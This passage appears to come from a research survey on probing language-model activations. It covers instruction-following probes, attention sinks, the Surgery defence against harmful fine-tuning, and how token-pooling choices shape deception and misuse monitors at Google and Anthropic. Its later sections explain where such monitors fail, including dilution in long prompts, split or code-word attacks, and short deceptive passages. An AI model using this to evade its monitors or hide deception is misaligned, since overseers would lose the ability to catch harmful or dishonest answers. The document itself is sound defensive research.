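Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, trained probes to predict whether a model follows its instructions. They combined 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé, with five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding certain keywords. A program checked whether each answer complied.

They read the states at three positions. What they call the first token is the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The middle token is halfway through the answer, and the last token is at its end. The table gives the AUROC in the earliest of the three layers they tested:

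| Model | First token, new tasks | Middle token, new tasks | Last token, new tasks | First token, new instruction type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Heo and colleagues suggest that a model's internal state may indicate whether it will comply before it starts writing. They think the middle tokens are less predictive because their states mostly concern the next word.

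Another explanation is that the probes detected the type of instruction. Suppose a model follows one type 90% of the time and another 30% of the time. With equal numbers of each, a probe that only distinguishes the two types has an AUROC of 0.81, even though it has no information about whether a particular answer followed its instruction. Such a probe would work on new tasks and fail on new instruction types, which is the pattern in the table. Success rates did differ between types, and Phi-3 followed one of them every time. Testing the probe within each type would show how much of the score remains when type can't contribute to it.

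The researchers also steered the models along the probe's direction at the end of the prompt, in the last layer. This raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points, while steering along random directions lowered it. A change after the last layer can affect only the next word, so any gain probably came from the response starting differently.

*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) seems to contradict these results. Their probes performed near chance on the template tokens before the answer, reached 85% to 95% accuracy within the answer, and peaked at the token that ends it. They conclude that models monitor their compliance while writing and do little planning beforehand.

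Their dataset makes the first result unavoidable. They collected the answers in advance and created failures by pairing a prompt with a correct answer to a different prompt. For example, a 20-word sentence became a failed answer to a request for five words. The model never chose between success and failure, and the causal mask prevents the template tokens from carrying information about an answer inserted after them. Their probes therefore test whether a model can recognise that text meets a requirement, but can't show whether it plans to meet one.

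A test of planning has to use answers the model wrote itself, as Heo and colleagues did. Trying more than one token position also helps. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a probe at every post-instruction token and layer to predict, before the answer begins, whether the model will succeed, then tests only the probe it selects.

### Planned length and written length

Probes trained on the same label can detect different things at different tokens. For example, a probe that predicts the final length of an answer must rely on a plan or on something in the prompt at the first generated token, because the model has written almost nothing. At the last generated token, the answer is complete, so the probe only needs to detect how much text there is.

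Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, ran this comparison in Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. They generated answers to 100 prompts with target lengths of 128 to 512 words, then fitted a linear model at each layer to predict the actual length from the state. At the first generated token, the predictions had almost no correlation with the actual length in the early layers. The correlation rose sharply around layer 10. At the last generated token, the correlation was already high by layer 2.

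The researchers describe the first result as planning and the second as awareness of length. The difference between their layers supports treating the two as separate signals. Tracking length could be simple, since a model already needs information about each token's position.

The evidence for planning is weaker because the prompt contains the target length. If a model usually comes close to the target, a probe can predict the actual length from the requested length. This also affects the comparison with the version of the model trained to control its length, which had the highest correlation. The requested length is a better predictor when a model follows length instructions more closely, even if its internal plan is no clearer. A researcher could test for planning by giving every prompt the same target length and checking whether the probe still predicts which answers will run long.

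Halfway through a 300-word answer, a signal that tracks the words written so far should correspond to 150, while a signal for the planned total should correspond to 300. A probe trained only on completed answers can't distinguish the two, because both equal the final length at the end.

### When the system message and the user disagree

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, trained probes at the final prompt token of Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether the model's answer to conflicting instructions would obey the system message, the user or neither. The AUROC rose quickly until about layer 10 and exceeded 0.89.

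Zeng also measured how much each instruction's tokens contributed directly to the first word of the answer. In about 26% of the conflicts, the two instructions pushed in opposite directions. This measure excludes any influence that first passes through later tokens, and Pola and Balasubramanian's results suggest that this indirect influence matters.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts between instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. Every model followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict. When instructions conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged from 10% in Llama 3.1 8B to 96%. As a control, the study also put both instructions in the user's message. Both Llama models and Qwen 2.5 7B followed the system's instruction less often than this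 control predicted, so placing it in the system message seems to have weakened it.

#### What the probes read

At the final prompt token of Llama 3.1 8B, the best probe predicted which of the two conflicting instructions the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier that knew only which conflict the prompt contained, how each instruction was worded and which one was in the system message reached 0.80, which means much of the outcome can be predicted without looking inside the model.

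The remaining gap probably overstates what the internal states add. The simple classifier gives each fact a separate weight and can't combine them. If a model always prefers prose to JSON, it follows the system instruction when that instruction is to write prose, but not when it is to write JSON. Predicting this requires combining two facts: which formats conflict and which one the system instruction requires. A classifier with a separate weight for each combination would be a stronger comparison.

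The researchers also trained probes at the last token of the system message in Qwen 2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. These probes worked well at that token but performed near chance at later ones. The user's message comes afterwards, so the state at that token can't reflect how the conflict ends. Although the labels are the same as at the final prompt token, a probe at the earlier token can use only the system message, for example by learning that the model rarely obeys a certain request.

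Qwen's highest probe score, 0.951, came from the last generated token. By then the model has already followed one of the conflicting instructions, so the probe may only be detecting whether the answer is in JSON.

#### Changing the winner

The researchers next steered Llama 3.1 8B on four of the conflicts. They averaged the four conflicts' probe directions from layer 12 and added the result to the model's states during generation. Among coherent answers, the share that followed the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. When they steered with the direction from the most accurate probe instead, the share reached only 15.6%.

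Part of the increase may come from steering the model towards a particular kind of output, rather than towards the system's instruction. The researchers ran each conflict twice, swapping which instruction came from the system and which from the user. In the JSON and verb-tense conflicts, system compliance rose to 85% and 95% respectively in one arrangement but stayed at its lowest level in the other. Steering that favoured prose over JSON, whoever asked for it, would produce the same pattern. The conflicts over list type and opening word are better evidence that steering changes which instruction the model follows, because compliance exceeded 65% in both arrangements.

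Steering during generation also doesn't show that the model settles the conflict at the final prompt token, where the researchers found the directions. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tests that position more directly on a related problem, using prompts with unstated requirements. For example, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash needs to bring the car.

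At the final prompt token, probes could detect whether such a requirement applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3 14B and 88.0% in gpt-oss-20b. The researchers then replaced the state at that token with one from a prompt that made the requirement explicit. This multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the tempting wrong one by about 600 in Qwen3 but had almost no effect in gpt-oss. The requirement was therefore readable from the final token in both models, but in this test that token's state influenced the answer only in Qwen3. gpt-oss might still use the information through another token or at a different layer.

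The same kind of patch could test conflicts between system and user instructions. It would copy activations from a prompt where the model follows the system instruction into a matched prompt where it follows the user instruction.

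## Attention sinks: much attention and perhaps little content

Attention weights can be a misleading guide to where a model gets its information, because the token that receives the most attention is often the first one in the prompt, which holds no information about the request. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of Llama 3.1 405B's attention goes to this token, which makes it an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a sink must also carry little information.

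### Why heads need somewhere to put their attention

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across sinks while trying to save memory on long texts. They measured the perplexity of Llama 2 13B, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 5,158 when the model kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens of the text and the most recent 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model's predictions depended on having tokens at the start but hardly on their content.

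The explanation lies in how a head computes its weights. Writing *s*ᵢⱼ for the score that results from comparing position *i* with position *j*, the softmax function gives:

*A*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*s*ᵢₗ)

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, and none can be exactly zero. A head that detects apostrophes must therefore put its attention somewhere even when the text has none. Every later token can attend to the first one, so heads can easily learn to put the unneeded attention there.

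In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained models with sigmoid attention, in which each weight depends only on its own score and the weights need not add up to 1. No sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters. They also found that the first token received over 30% of the attention, on average, in 99.0% of the heads in the Llama 3 8B base model and 98.9% of those in its chat version, so sinks come from pre-training rather than safety training.

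A sink is harmless only if the head also copies little from it. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. The apostrophe had the largest value vector and the first token the smallest, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

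### Attention weight and contribution

Suppose a head divides its attention between a sink and the word "assistant" in the header:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "assistant" | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The "assistant" token contributes more than five times as much as the sink, although the sink receives most of the head's attention weight.

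Now suppose that on a harmful request, the head moves 0.2 of its weight from the sink to "assistant". The sink's contribution falls to 0.07, and that of "assistant" triples to 1.5. The sink's own state hasn't changed, but the less attention it takes, the more the head copies from other positions. A sink can therefore take part in a safety computation without holding any information about harm. Leong and colleagues measured a shift of attention towards the template, which may partly work this way.

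### Competing accounts of what sinks are for

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep deep models from mixing too much information between tokens. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' states if they had removed the first token.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, propose that sinks help heads adjust their output and bias some heads towards nearby words. They also found that neither sinks nor the extreme values that usually accompany them are necessary for good language modelling. One way to remove sinks is to add a gate, which multiplies a head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1, so the head can switch off without a sink. Kim, Shin and Park report in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) that such a gate cut the attention on the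 first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and that Qwen3-Next now uses one. The drop supports the view that sinks mainly let heads do nothing.

However, some sinks may do more. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a dispute between that view and one in which the model stores information at the sink for later use. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), which concerns image-recognition models, similarly distinguishes sinks that contribute nothing from sinks that broadcast the same content to many positions. Both kinds produce the same stripe in an attention map, so telling them apart requires looking at the value vectors.

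### Can a sink hold information about harm?

A fixed marker at the start of the prompt can't carry information about the request, because the causal mask keeps it from attending to later tokens. Its state is the same for every request, so patching that state from a harmless request into a harmful one can't change anything.

The model still depends on this state. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few numbers in it are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, the largest averaged about 2,557, while the median was about 0.2. Setting four of these massive activations to zero cut average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. The model needs these numbers for every request, but they don't vary enough between requests to matter, so zeroing them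 doesn't show where the model recognises harm.

#### Punctuation with massive activations

Other tokens can also become sinks, and their positions depend on the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in Llama 2 13B. In Llama 2 7B, they also appeared at the first full stop or line break, and in Mistral 7B at further punctuation and words such as "and". If one of these tokens comes after a harmful word, the causal mask allows its state to contain information about harm.

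Attention heads would have trouble reading it, though. Before each attention layer, the model normalises every state, dividing it by its length and multiplying by the square root of its width:

normalised *x* = √*d* · *x* / ‖*x*‖

In Llama 2 7B, *d* is 4,096, so √*d* is 64. A state with the two largest massive activations, about 2,557 and −1,507, has a length of about 2,970. A harm signal of size 1 in that state would reach the heads as 64 / 2,970, or about 0.02, compared with 2 in an ordinary state of length 32.

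Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that normalisation makes tokens with massive activations nearly identical. This affects only the normalised copy, and the differences between the tokens can remain in the residual stream. A probe that rescales each number separately might therefore detect harm at a full stop that the attention heads can barely distinguish from any other sink. The last layers cancel the massive activations, which may make the signal easier to read, but by then few layers remain to use it.

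#### Template tokens after the instruction

A token can attract extra attention without these extreme values. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that boundary tokens received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as content tokens but had ordinary values in the massive dimensions. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) studied 11 model families and found weaker sinks that form in the middle layers and last for varying numbers of layers. A token that becomes a sink in the middle layers has already had many layers to gather information from earlier words.

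The post-instruction tokens may belong with these weaker sinks, or they may not be sinks at all. They come after the request, and Leong and colleagues' patching shows that they carry information that affects refusal. They may attract attention partly because of that information, whereas a sink attracts attention regardless of its content. Their role in recognising harm may also differ between models. In a role-playing jailbreak that *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* examined, the words of the harmful request raised a detector's score in all three models, while the effect of the template tokens varied.

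The clearest case of a template token that looks like a sink but has content comes from image generators. Qwen-Image uses a language model to process the user's description, so its input includes chat-template tokens. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that on one set of short descriptions, the five template tokens received 76% of the attention that the image tokens paid to text. At first these tokens held little information about the description, and replacing them with an average over 100 other descriptions usually left the image almost unchanged. But once generation began, they picked up the object's identity from the image tokens, and interventions showed that the generator relied on them to preserve that identity.

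This can't happen in the same way in a chat model, because it depends on Qwen-Image's text and image tokens attending to each other in both directions. But it shows that a stripe in an attention map is not evidence that a token has no content.

### The Surgery defence

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, link sinks to safety more directly. They studied harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer's training data contains harmful examples that weaken a model's refusals. Their method starts by finding the token that receives the most attention across all heads. A head's sink value, *α*, is the average weight that the other tokens give to this one. The sink divergence of head *h* compares two sets of conversations:

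*d*ₕ = *α*ₕ(harmful requests with harmful answers) − *α*ₕ(harmful requests with safe answers)

About half the heads had a positive divergence and half a negative one. Liu and colleagues propose that the sign separates the heads that learn harmful behaviour from the rest. Their defence adds a penalty for positive values to the ordinary training loss, with *λ* setting its strength:

loss = fine-tuning loss + *λ* · average over heads of max(0, *d*ₕ)

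They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers, and accuracy on new mathematics problems. The fourth column is a variant that penalises something other than sinks:

| Model | Unsafe answers: no defence | Unsafe answers: best rival defence | Unsafe answers: penalty on head outputs | Unsafe answers: Surgery | Maths accuracy: no defence | Maths accuracy: Surgery |
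|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6% | 14.8% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3% | 9.5% | 11.6% | 8.2% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27.3% | 17.2% | not reported | 11.3% | 90.7% | 89.7% |

Surgery also worked on harmful requests from HarmBench, where it reduced Llama's unsafe answers from 28.75% to 9.5%, compared with 20.75% for the best competing defence. In these tests, it is an effective defence that does little harm to performance on the task the customer wanted.

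#### What sink divergence measures

The results don't show that the sink carries a harm signal. When the sink is the first token, its state is identical in both sets of conversations. Both sets also contain the same requests, so the causal mask makes the attention within each request identical. Any difference in a head's behaviour must come from the answer tokens. Sink divergence therefore reflects how the model processes harmful and safe answers, not how it recognises a harmful request.

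Part of the divergence could also come from text length. Gu and colleagues found that sinks tend to look weaker in longer texts, so comparing short refusals with long harmful answers could produce a difference unrelated to harm.

The evidence linking individual heads to harm is weak. Almost any measure that varies around zero will split heads into positive and negative groups. When Liu and colleagues raised the share of harmful training data from 0 to 50% under a rival defence, the number of heads with positive divergence rose only from 553 to 580, out of 1,024 in Llama 3 8B. They also switched off heads from each group, which should be the strongest test, but one passage of the paper reports that switching off positive heads reduces harmful behaviour and another reports that it increases it.

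#### A penalty that ignores sinks

The variant in the table replaces sink values with output size, penalising heads whose outputs are larger on harmful answers than on safe ones. It put about half the heads in a different group than sink divergence did. At its best setting, it still protected Llama almost as well as Surgery did, though it did worse on Gemma.

If attending to a sink lets a head output almost nothing, the two penalties should push heads in opposite directions. Surgery makes heads attend less to the sink on harmful answers, which should make their outputs larger, while the variant makes their outputs smaller. Since both helped, most of the benefit may come from training the heads to process harmful and safe answers differently, which both penalties do. Penalising attention to an ordinary token would test this. If that worked as well, sinks would be just one convenient place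 to measure the heads.

#### Other links between sinks and safety

Other safety research also uses sinks to choose positions. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) treats them as signs that a reasoning model is moving from one phase of reasoning to the next, and uses attention to decide where to insert safety reminders. The method requires only that sinks coincide with these transitions, not that they cause them. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that content near the start of a prompt, where sinks usually form, can have an unusually strong effect on safety-related behaviour.

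### How sinks distort averages

Massive activations cause problems even for researchers who aren't studying sinks. They persist through most of the middle layers, where researchers often look for refusal directions, and a single one can outweigh everything else in an average. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) notes that in models with strong massive activations, the average state is concentrated on those few activations.

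Suppose a researcher averages the states over all tokens in each prompt, including the first, and then computes a difference in means. The first token has a massive activation of 2,557, and the other tokens have roughly 0 in that dimension. The harmful prompts have 16 tokens and the harmless ones 32. A second dimension contains a real harm signal, which is 2 higher on average for harmful prompts:

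| | Massive dimension | Harm dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 2,557 / 16 ≈ 160 | 2 |
| Harmless prompts | 2,557 / 32 ≈ 80 | 0 |
| Difference in means | 80 | 2 |

The resulting direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.025 with the harm dimension. It almost entirely measures prompt length, although the first token's state is the same in every case. Ablating this direction would also reduce the massive activation at the first token from 2,557 to less than 2, which could break the model as zeroing did. With prompts of equal length, the massive activations would cancel out.

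#### Directions from a single position

Reading activations at only one position avoids this problem unless some prompts have a massive activation there. In Llama 2 7B, the last instruction token could be such a position. If a prompt has no system message and no earlier full stop or line break, a full stop at the end of the request is the first in the sequence and gets a massive activation, while a question mark there doesn't.

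Suppose this activation is 800, and 60% of the harmful requests but 40% of the harmless ones end this way. The difference in means will then contain 0.2 × 800 = 160 in that dimension because of punctuation, not harm. Ending every prompt the same way may not be enough, because the massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured varied by about 5.5% between texts, which would be 44 for a value of 800. With 128 prompts of each kind, chance alone would typically produce a difference in means of about 5.5, still larger than the harm signal of 2.

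Cosine similarity has the same weakness. The states (800, 2) and (800, −2) have opposite harm signals but a cosine similarity above 0.9999, so a comparison of whole states would treat them as the same.

#### Finding the tokens to exclude

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token and any other token whose hidden state has a much larger norm than the rest. Researchers who need a position with massive activations can instead drop the affected dimensions, since there are usually only a few and they are the same for every prompt.

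Researchers have to find the sink tokens in the exact prompt format they use. *House of Cards* (2024) found that in Mistral 7B, the massive activations were on the first full stop when the text had no start marker, and moved to the marker when one was added at the beginning. A script that omits the marker can therefore change which token needs excluding. A rule for finding sinks in one model may also fail on another. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) needed a different measure of sinks for GPT-OSS, and found no single layer in Qwen3.6 at which a lasting sink forms.

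## How the choice of position biases probes and monitors

Leaving sink tokens out of an average removes one source of error, but the designer of a monitor still has to decide which other tokens to score and how to combine their scores into one decision. These choices determine which harmful answers the monitor can catch, and they can make a probe look better in tests than it will be in use.

### Seven ways to score one answer

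Suppose a company wants to block answers in which a model deceives the user. A typical answer has 400 tokens, and the deception takes up 20 of them. A probe gives scores to tokens, and the monitor blocks the answer if the resulting score passes a threshold. The main options have different blind spots:

| What the monitor uses | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|
| Final prompt token | deception that the model settles on while writing |
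| Last generated token | a passage that has little effect on the state at the end of the answer |
| Mean over the answer | a short passage in a long answer |
| Maximum over the answer | weak evidence spread over many tokens |
| Highest average in a moving window | passages much shorter or longer than the window |
| Average with learned attention weights | deception unlike the training examples |
| Added token, such as an inserted header or the reply to a follow-up question | anything that the model does not bring together at that token |

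A monitor can act before the answer begins only if it reads the final prompt token. An added token is always the same, which makes its states easy to compare, but the model has to process extra text. The four rules that combine scores from the whole answer need no extra text.

### Averages, maximums and windows

Suppose the deceptive tokens score 4 on average and the others 0, and each score also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The deception raises the mean over the answer by:

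20 × 4 / 400 = 0.2

Whether that is enough depends on how much the mean varies between honest answers, which is its standard error:

standard error = 1 / √(number of independent readings)

If all 400 scores vary independently, the standard error is 0.05, and the deception raises the mean by four standard errors. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the 400 tokens carry as much information as 25 independent readings, the standard error is 0.2, and the deception raises the mean by one standard error. At a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, the monitor would catch 95% of deceptive answers with independent scores but 9% with correlated ones.

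The maximum avoids this dilution, but every token is another chance of a false alarm. If each honest token has a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the share of honest answers that the monitor flags is:

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

To flag only 1% of honest answers, the designer has to lower the rate per token to 0.0025%. If the random variation follows a normal distribution, this means raising the threshold from about 3.1 to 4.1. Twenty tokens that score around 4 will almost certainly include one above it, but weaker evidence may not. This table gives the share of deceptive answers that each rule catches when it flags 1% of honest ones and the tokens are independent:

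| Evidence in the answer | Mean | Maximum | Best 20-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 neighbouring tokens score 4 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20 neighbouring tokens score 1.5 | 20% | 11% | over 99% |
| all 400 tokens score 0.3 | over 99% | 3% | under 50% |

The window does well in the first two rows partly because it is exactly as long as the passage. No rule is best in all three rows, so the choice depends on whether the designer expects a single false sentence or a misleading tone throughout.

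Attention pooling is meant to learn this from data. It gives each token a relevance score, turns these into weights with a softmax, and averages the probe's scores using those weights. Suppose the 20 deceptive tokens have relevance scores 3 higher than the rest. Each then gets e³, or about 20, times the weight of an ordinary token, so together they get 51% of the weight and the pooled score is about 2 instead of 0.2.

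This advantage has less effect as the text gets longer, because the total weight of the ordinary tokens grows. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, 50 harmful tokens with the same advantage would get only 0.1% of the weight. To get half the weight, they would need relevance scores 9.8 higher than the other tokens' scores.

### Pooling in real probes

Bajwa and Poesio compared pooling rules in Llama 3.1 8B for three behaviours: deception, recognising high-stakes conversations, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each, they defined a detection mask, the set of tokens the probe may read. The mask covered the assistant's words for deception and sycophancy, and every speaker's words for high-stakes conversations, because any turn can raise the stakes.

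The table gives the AUROC of their logistic regression probes, followed by the share of positive examples caught at a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Test | Last token | Mean | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, same kind of data as in training | 0.968 (68.4%) | 0.993 (86.2%) | 0.996 (94.4%) |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.686 (5.5%) | 0.774 (5.1%) | 0.755 (7.3%) |
| Deception, role-play | 0.554 (1.1%) | 0.706 (7.8%) | 0.657 (4.9%) |
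| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.847 (5.2%) | 0.825 (4.6%) | 0.861 (5.0%) |

Probes that read only the last token did worst on high stakes and deception, where the evidence can be anywhere in the text, but they did better on sycophancy than probes that average over tokens. The sycophantic and candid replies had nearly identical wording until the last content word, which either repeated the user's mistake or corrected it, so averaging diluted the one informative word. In one example, the attention probe gave that word 0.38 of its weight, whereas equal weights over the reply's roughly 12 tokens would have given it 0.08. On the arithmetic test, a difference-in-means probe at the last token did best, with an AUROC of 0.879 and a catch rate of 20%.

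The drop between the first two rows matters more than the differences within any row. On real conversations, every logistic regression probe missed more than 90% of the high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, even though some had respectable AUROCs. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor runs at a single threshold, usually one that allows very few false alarms.

The masks left out template tokens to avoid diluting the average. Dilution would not change the order of the scores if every example lost the same share of its signal and random variation, but shorter messages lose a larger share. Suppose the template has 26 tokens that score 0, and the words of two equally serious messages score 2 on average. If each word is one token, a 20-word message would have a mean of 0.87 and a 100-word message a mean of 1.59, so the probe would rank the longer one higher only because of its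 length.

#### Does learned attention help?

Results for attention pooling conflict. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) found that it gave the strongest safety probe in Llama 3.2 1B, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found it consistently worse than mean pooling when scoring the tokens of model answers. The second study suggests this is because an attention probe must also learn which tokens matter, and has little data to learn this from if harmful examples are rare. Balancing the two classes reduced that problem, but attention pooling still did worse.

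Unequal training can also distort such comparisons. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) trained its mean and last-token probes for 200 passes over the data but its moving-window and attention probes for only one. A difference in performance between the two groups could come from the pooling rule or the amount of training.

### What the 2,000-probe comparison says about position

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B while varying four factors. An analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a result among the factors behind it, gave these shares:

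| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts that asked for honesty or deception in training | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements in the training data | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A factor's effect is proportional to the square root of its share. If changing the prompts typically moved the AUROC by 0.10 in Gemma, changing the tokens would typically have moved it by about 0.009. Someone training this type of probe should therefore spend more time on the prompts than on choosing among these token sets.

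The result doesn't show that position is unimportant in general, because a factor's share depends on how widely the researchers varied it. The study's prompts ranged from overt lying to behaviours such as joking, but it compared only five token options: the first five or ten answer tokens, all but the last five or ten, and the template tokens. All of them come after the instruction to be honest or deceptive, so each can carry information about it. The comparison did not include the maximum over tokens, a moving window or a follow-up question. An overall share can also hide cases where a position helps with one kind of deception and hurts with another.

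The choice of training set mattered little, even though one set contained only template tokens and no statements. This suggests that the probes mostly learned to detect the instruction, which is readable at many positions. The choice of tokens could matter much more for a property that exists only in a few words of an answer.

### How deployed probes score tokens

Google and Anthropic have both described probes for real products. They chose different token positions, mainly because they wanted to act at different times.

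#### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. The study's probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash at the tokens of the user's input, including earlier turns of the conversation. The study did not test whether these probes could stop an answer partway through.

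Long prompts were the main difficulty. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and set their thresholds on short prompts too. They then tested them on very long ones, with the benign prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. In the attacks, a short harmful request came before, after or within the code:

| Scoring rule | Benign long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
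|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Learned attention | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Maximum, in training and scoring | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Maximum, with more sets of weights | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Learned attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Learned attention, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The first two rows show dilution and the next three show accumulating false alarms, as expected from the arithmetic. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged no long prompts and missed most attacks, which contradicts their statement that attention probes flag too many long prompts.

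The probe selected for further tests used 10-token windows. An attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better, but training it cost 22 times as much. The windows solved only the length problem. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as stories. Some multi-turn attacks may become clear only when several turns are read together, so a 10-token window can reveal them only if the model has already combined those turns in its states.

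#### Anthropic's probes on prompts

Anthropic began with prompts as well. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared three ways to detect requests about biological weapons in a Claude 3 model. One probe used the mean over the prompt. Another was trained in the same way, but scored a prompt by the highest value of a moving average:

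new average = ½ · current token's score + ½ · previous average

The last three tokens carry 87.5% of the weight in this average, so it behaves like a very short window. The third probe read the end of an added suffix, a question about whether the input contained harmful biological information.

The moving average and the suffix performed about equally well, better than a separate classifier using about 2% of the main model's compute but worse than one using about 9%. The mean probe did worse than even the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. The suffix also made the model process more text before it could answer, which added 3% to the computation in the researchers' illustrative figures, compared with 0.1% for the other probes. A suffix may still be worth the extra computation for a property that the model does not work out unless asked.

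#### Anthropic's probe on the answer

A monitor that reads only the prompt has trouble with requests that an attacker has split into pieces. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an attack in which the words of a harmful question are scattered through a computer program and the model has to put them together. The question may only become recognisable once the model starts to answer. A monitor that reads only the answer has trouble when an attacker uses the prompt to tell the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with code words.

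Their system therefore judges the answer together with the prompt. A linear probe at the answer tokens can do this because the model attends to the prompt when it processes those tokens. The probe scores every token as the model writes, using the states from all layers. If the score gets too high, a separate language model also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

Each conversation used to train such a probe has one label, but the probe makes a prediction at every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless sentence and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. With ordinary training, the shared sentence is labelled harmful in one example and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards a 50% prediction there. The researchers avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens that score highest. If the smoothed score is −3 in the opening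 and 3 in the dangerous part, a dangerous token gets e⁶, or about 400, times the weight of an opening one, so the opening has little effect on training.

During training, the probe also averages its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token cannot cause an answer to be flagged. In deployment, it uses a moving average instead, which needs less memory. In tests on past attacks, combining this smoothing with the weighting worked better than either alone.

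From December 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

The 0.05% is close to a false-alarm rate if nearly all the traffic was harmless, but there is no similar figure for attacks missed in real use. The evidence on missed attacks comes from about 198,000 deliberate attempts to break the system, which found one serious weakness. Anthropic's previous system had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck.

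About 1.4% of a fixed set of past attacks got past the probe at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary chats. This test counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the answer at any point. When a monitor scores an answer as the user reads it, a late flag may come after the user has read the dangerous part.

A monitor that checks every token and stops at the first high score in effect takes the maximum score over the conversation, however it computes the score at each token. A false alarm therefore becomes more likely as the conversation gets longer, and a threshold that works for short chats may be too low for long ones.

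### Choosing the best position on the test data

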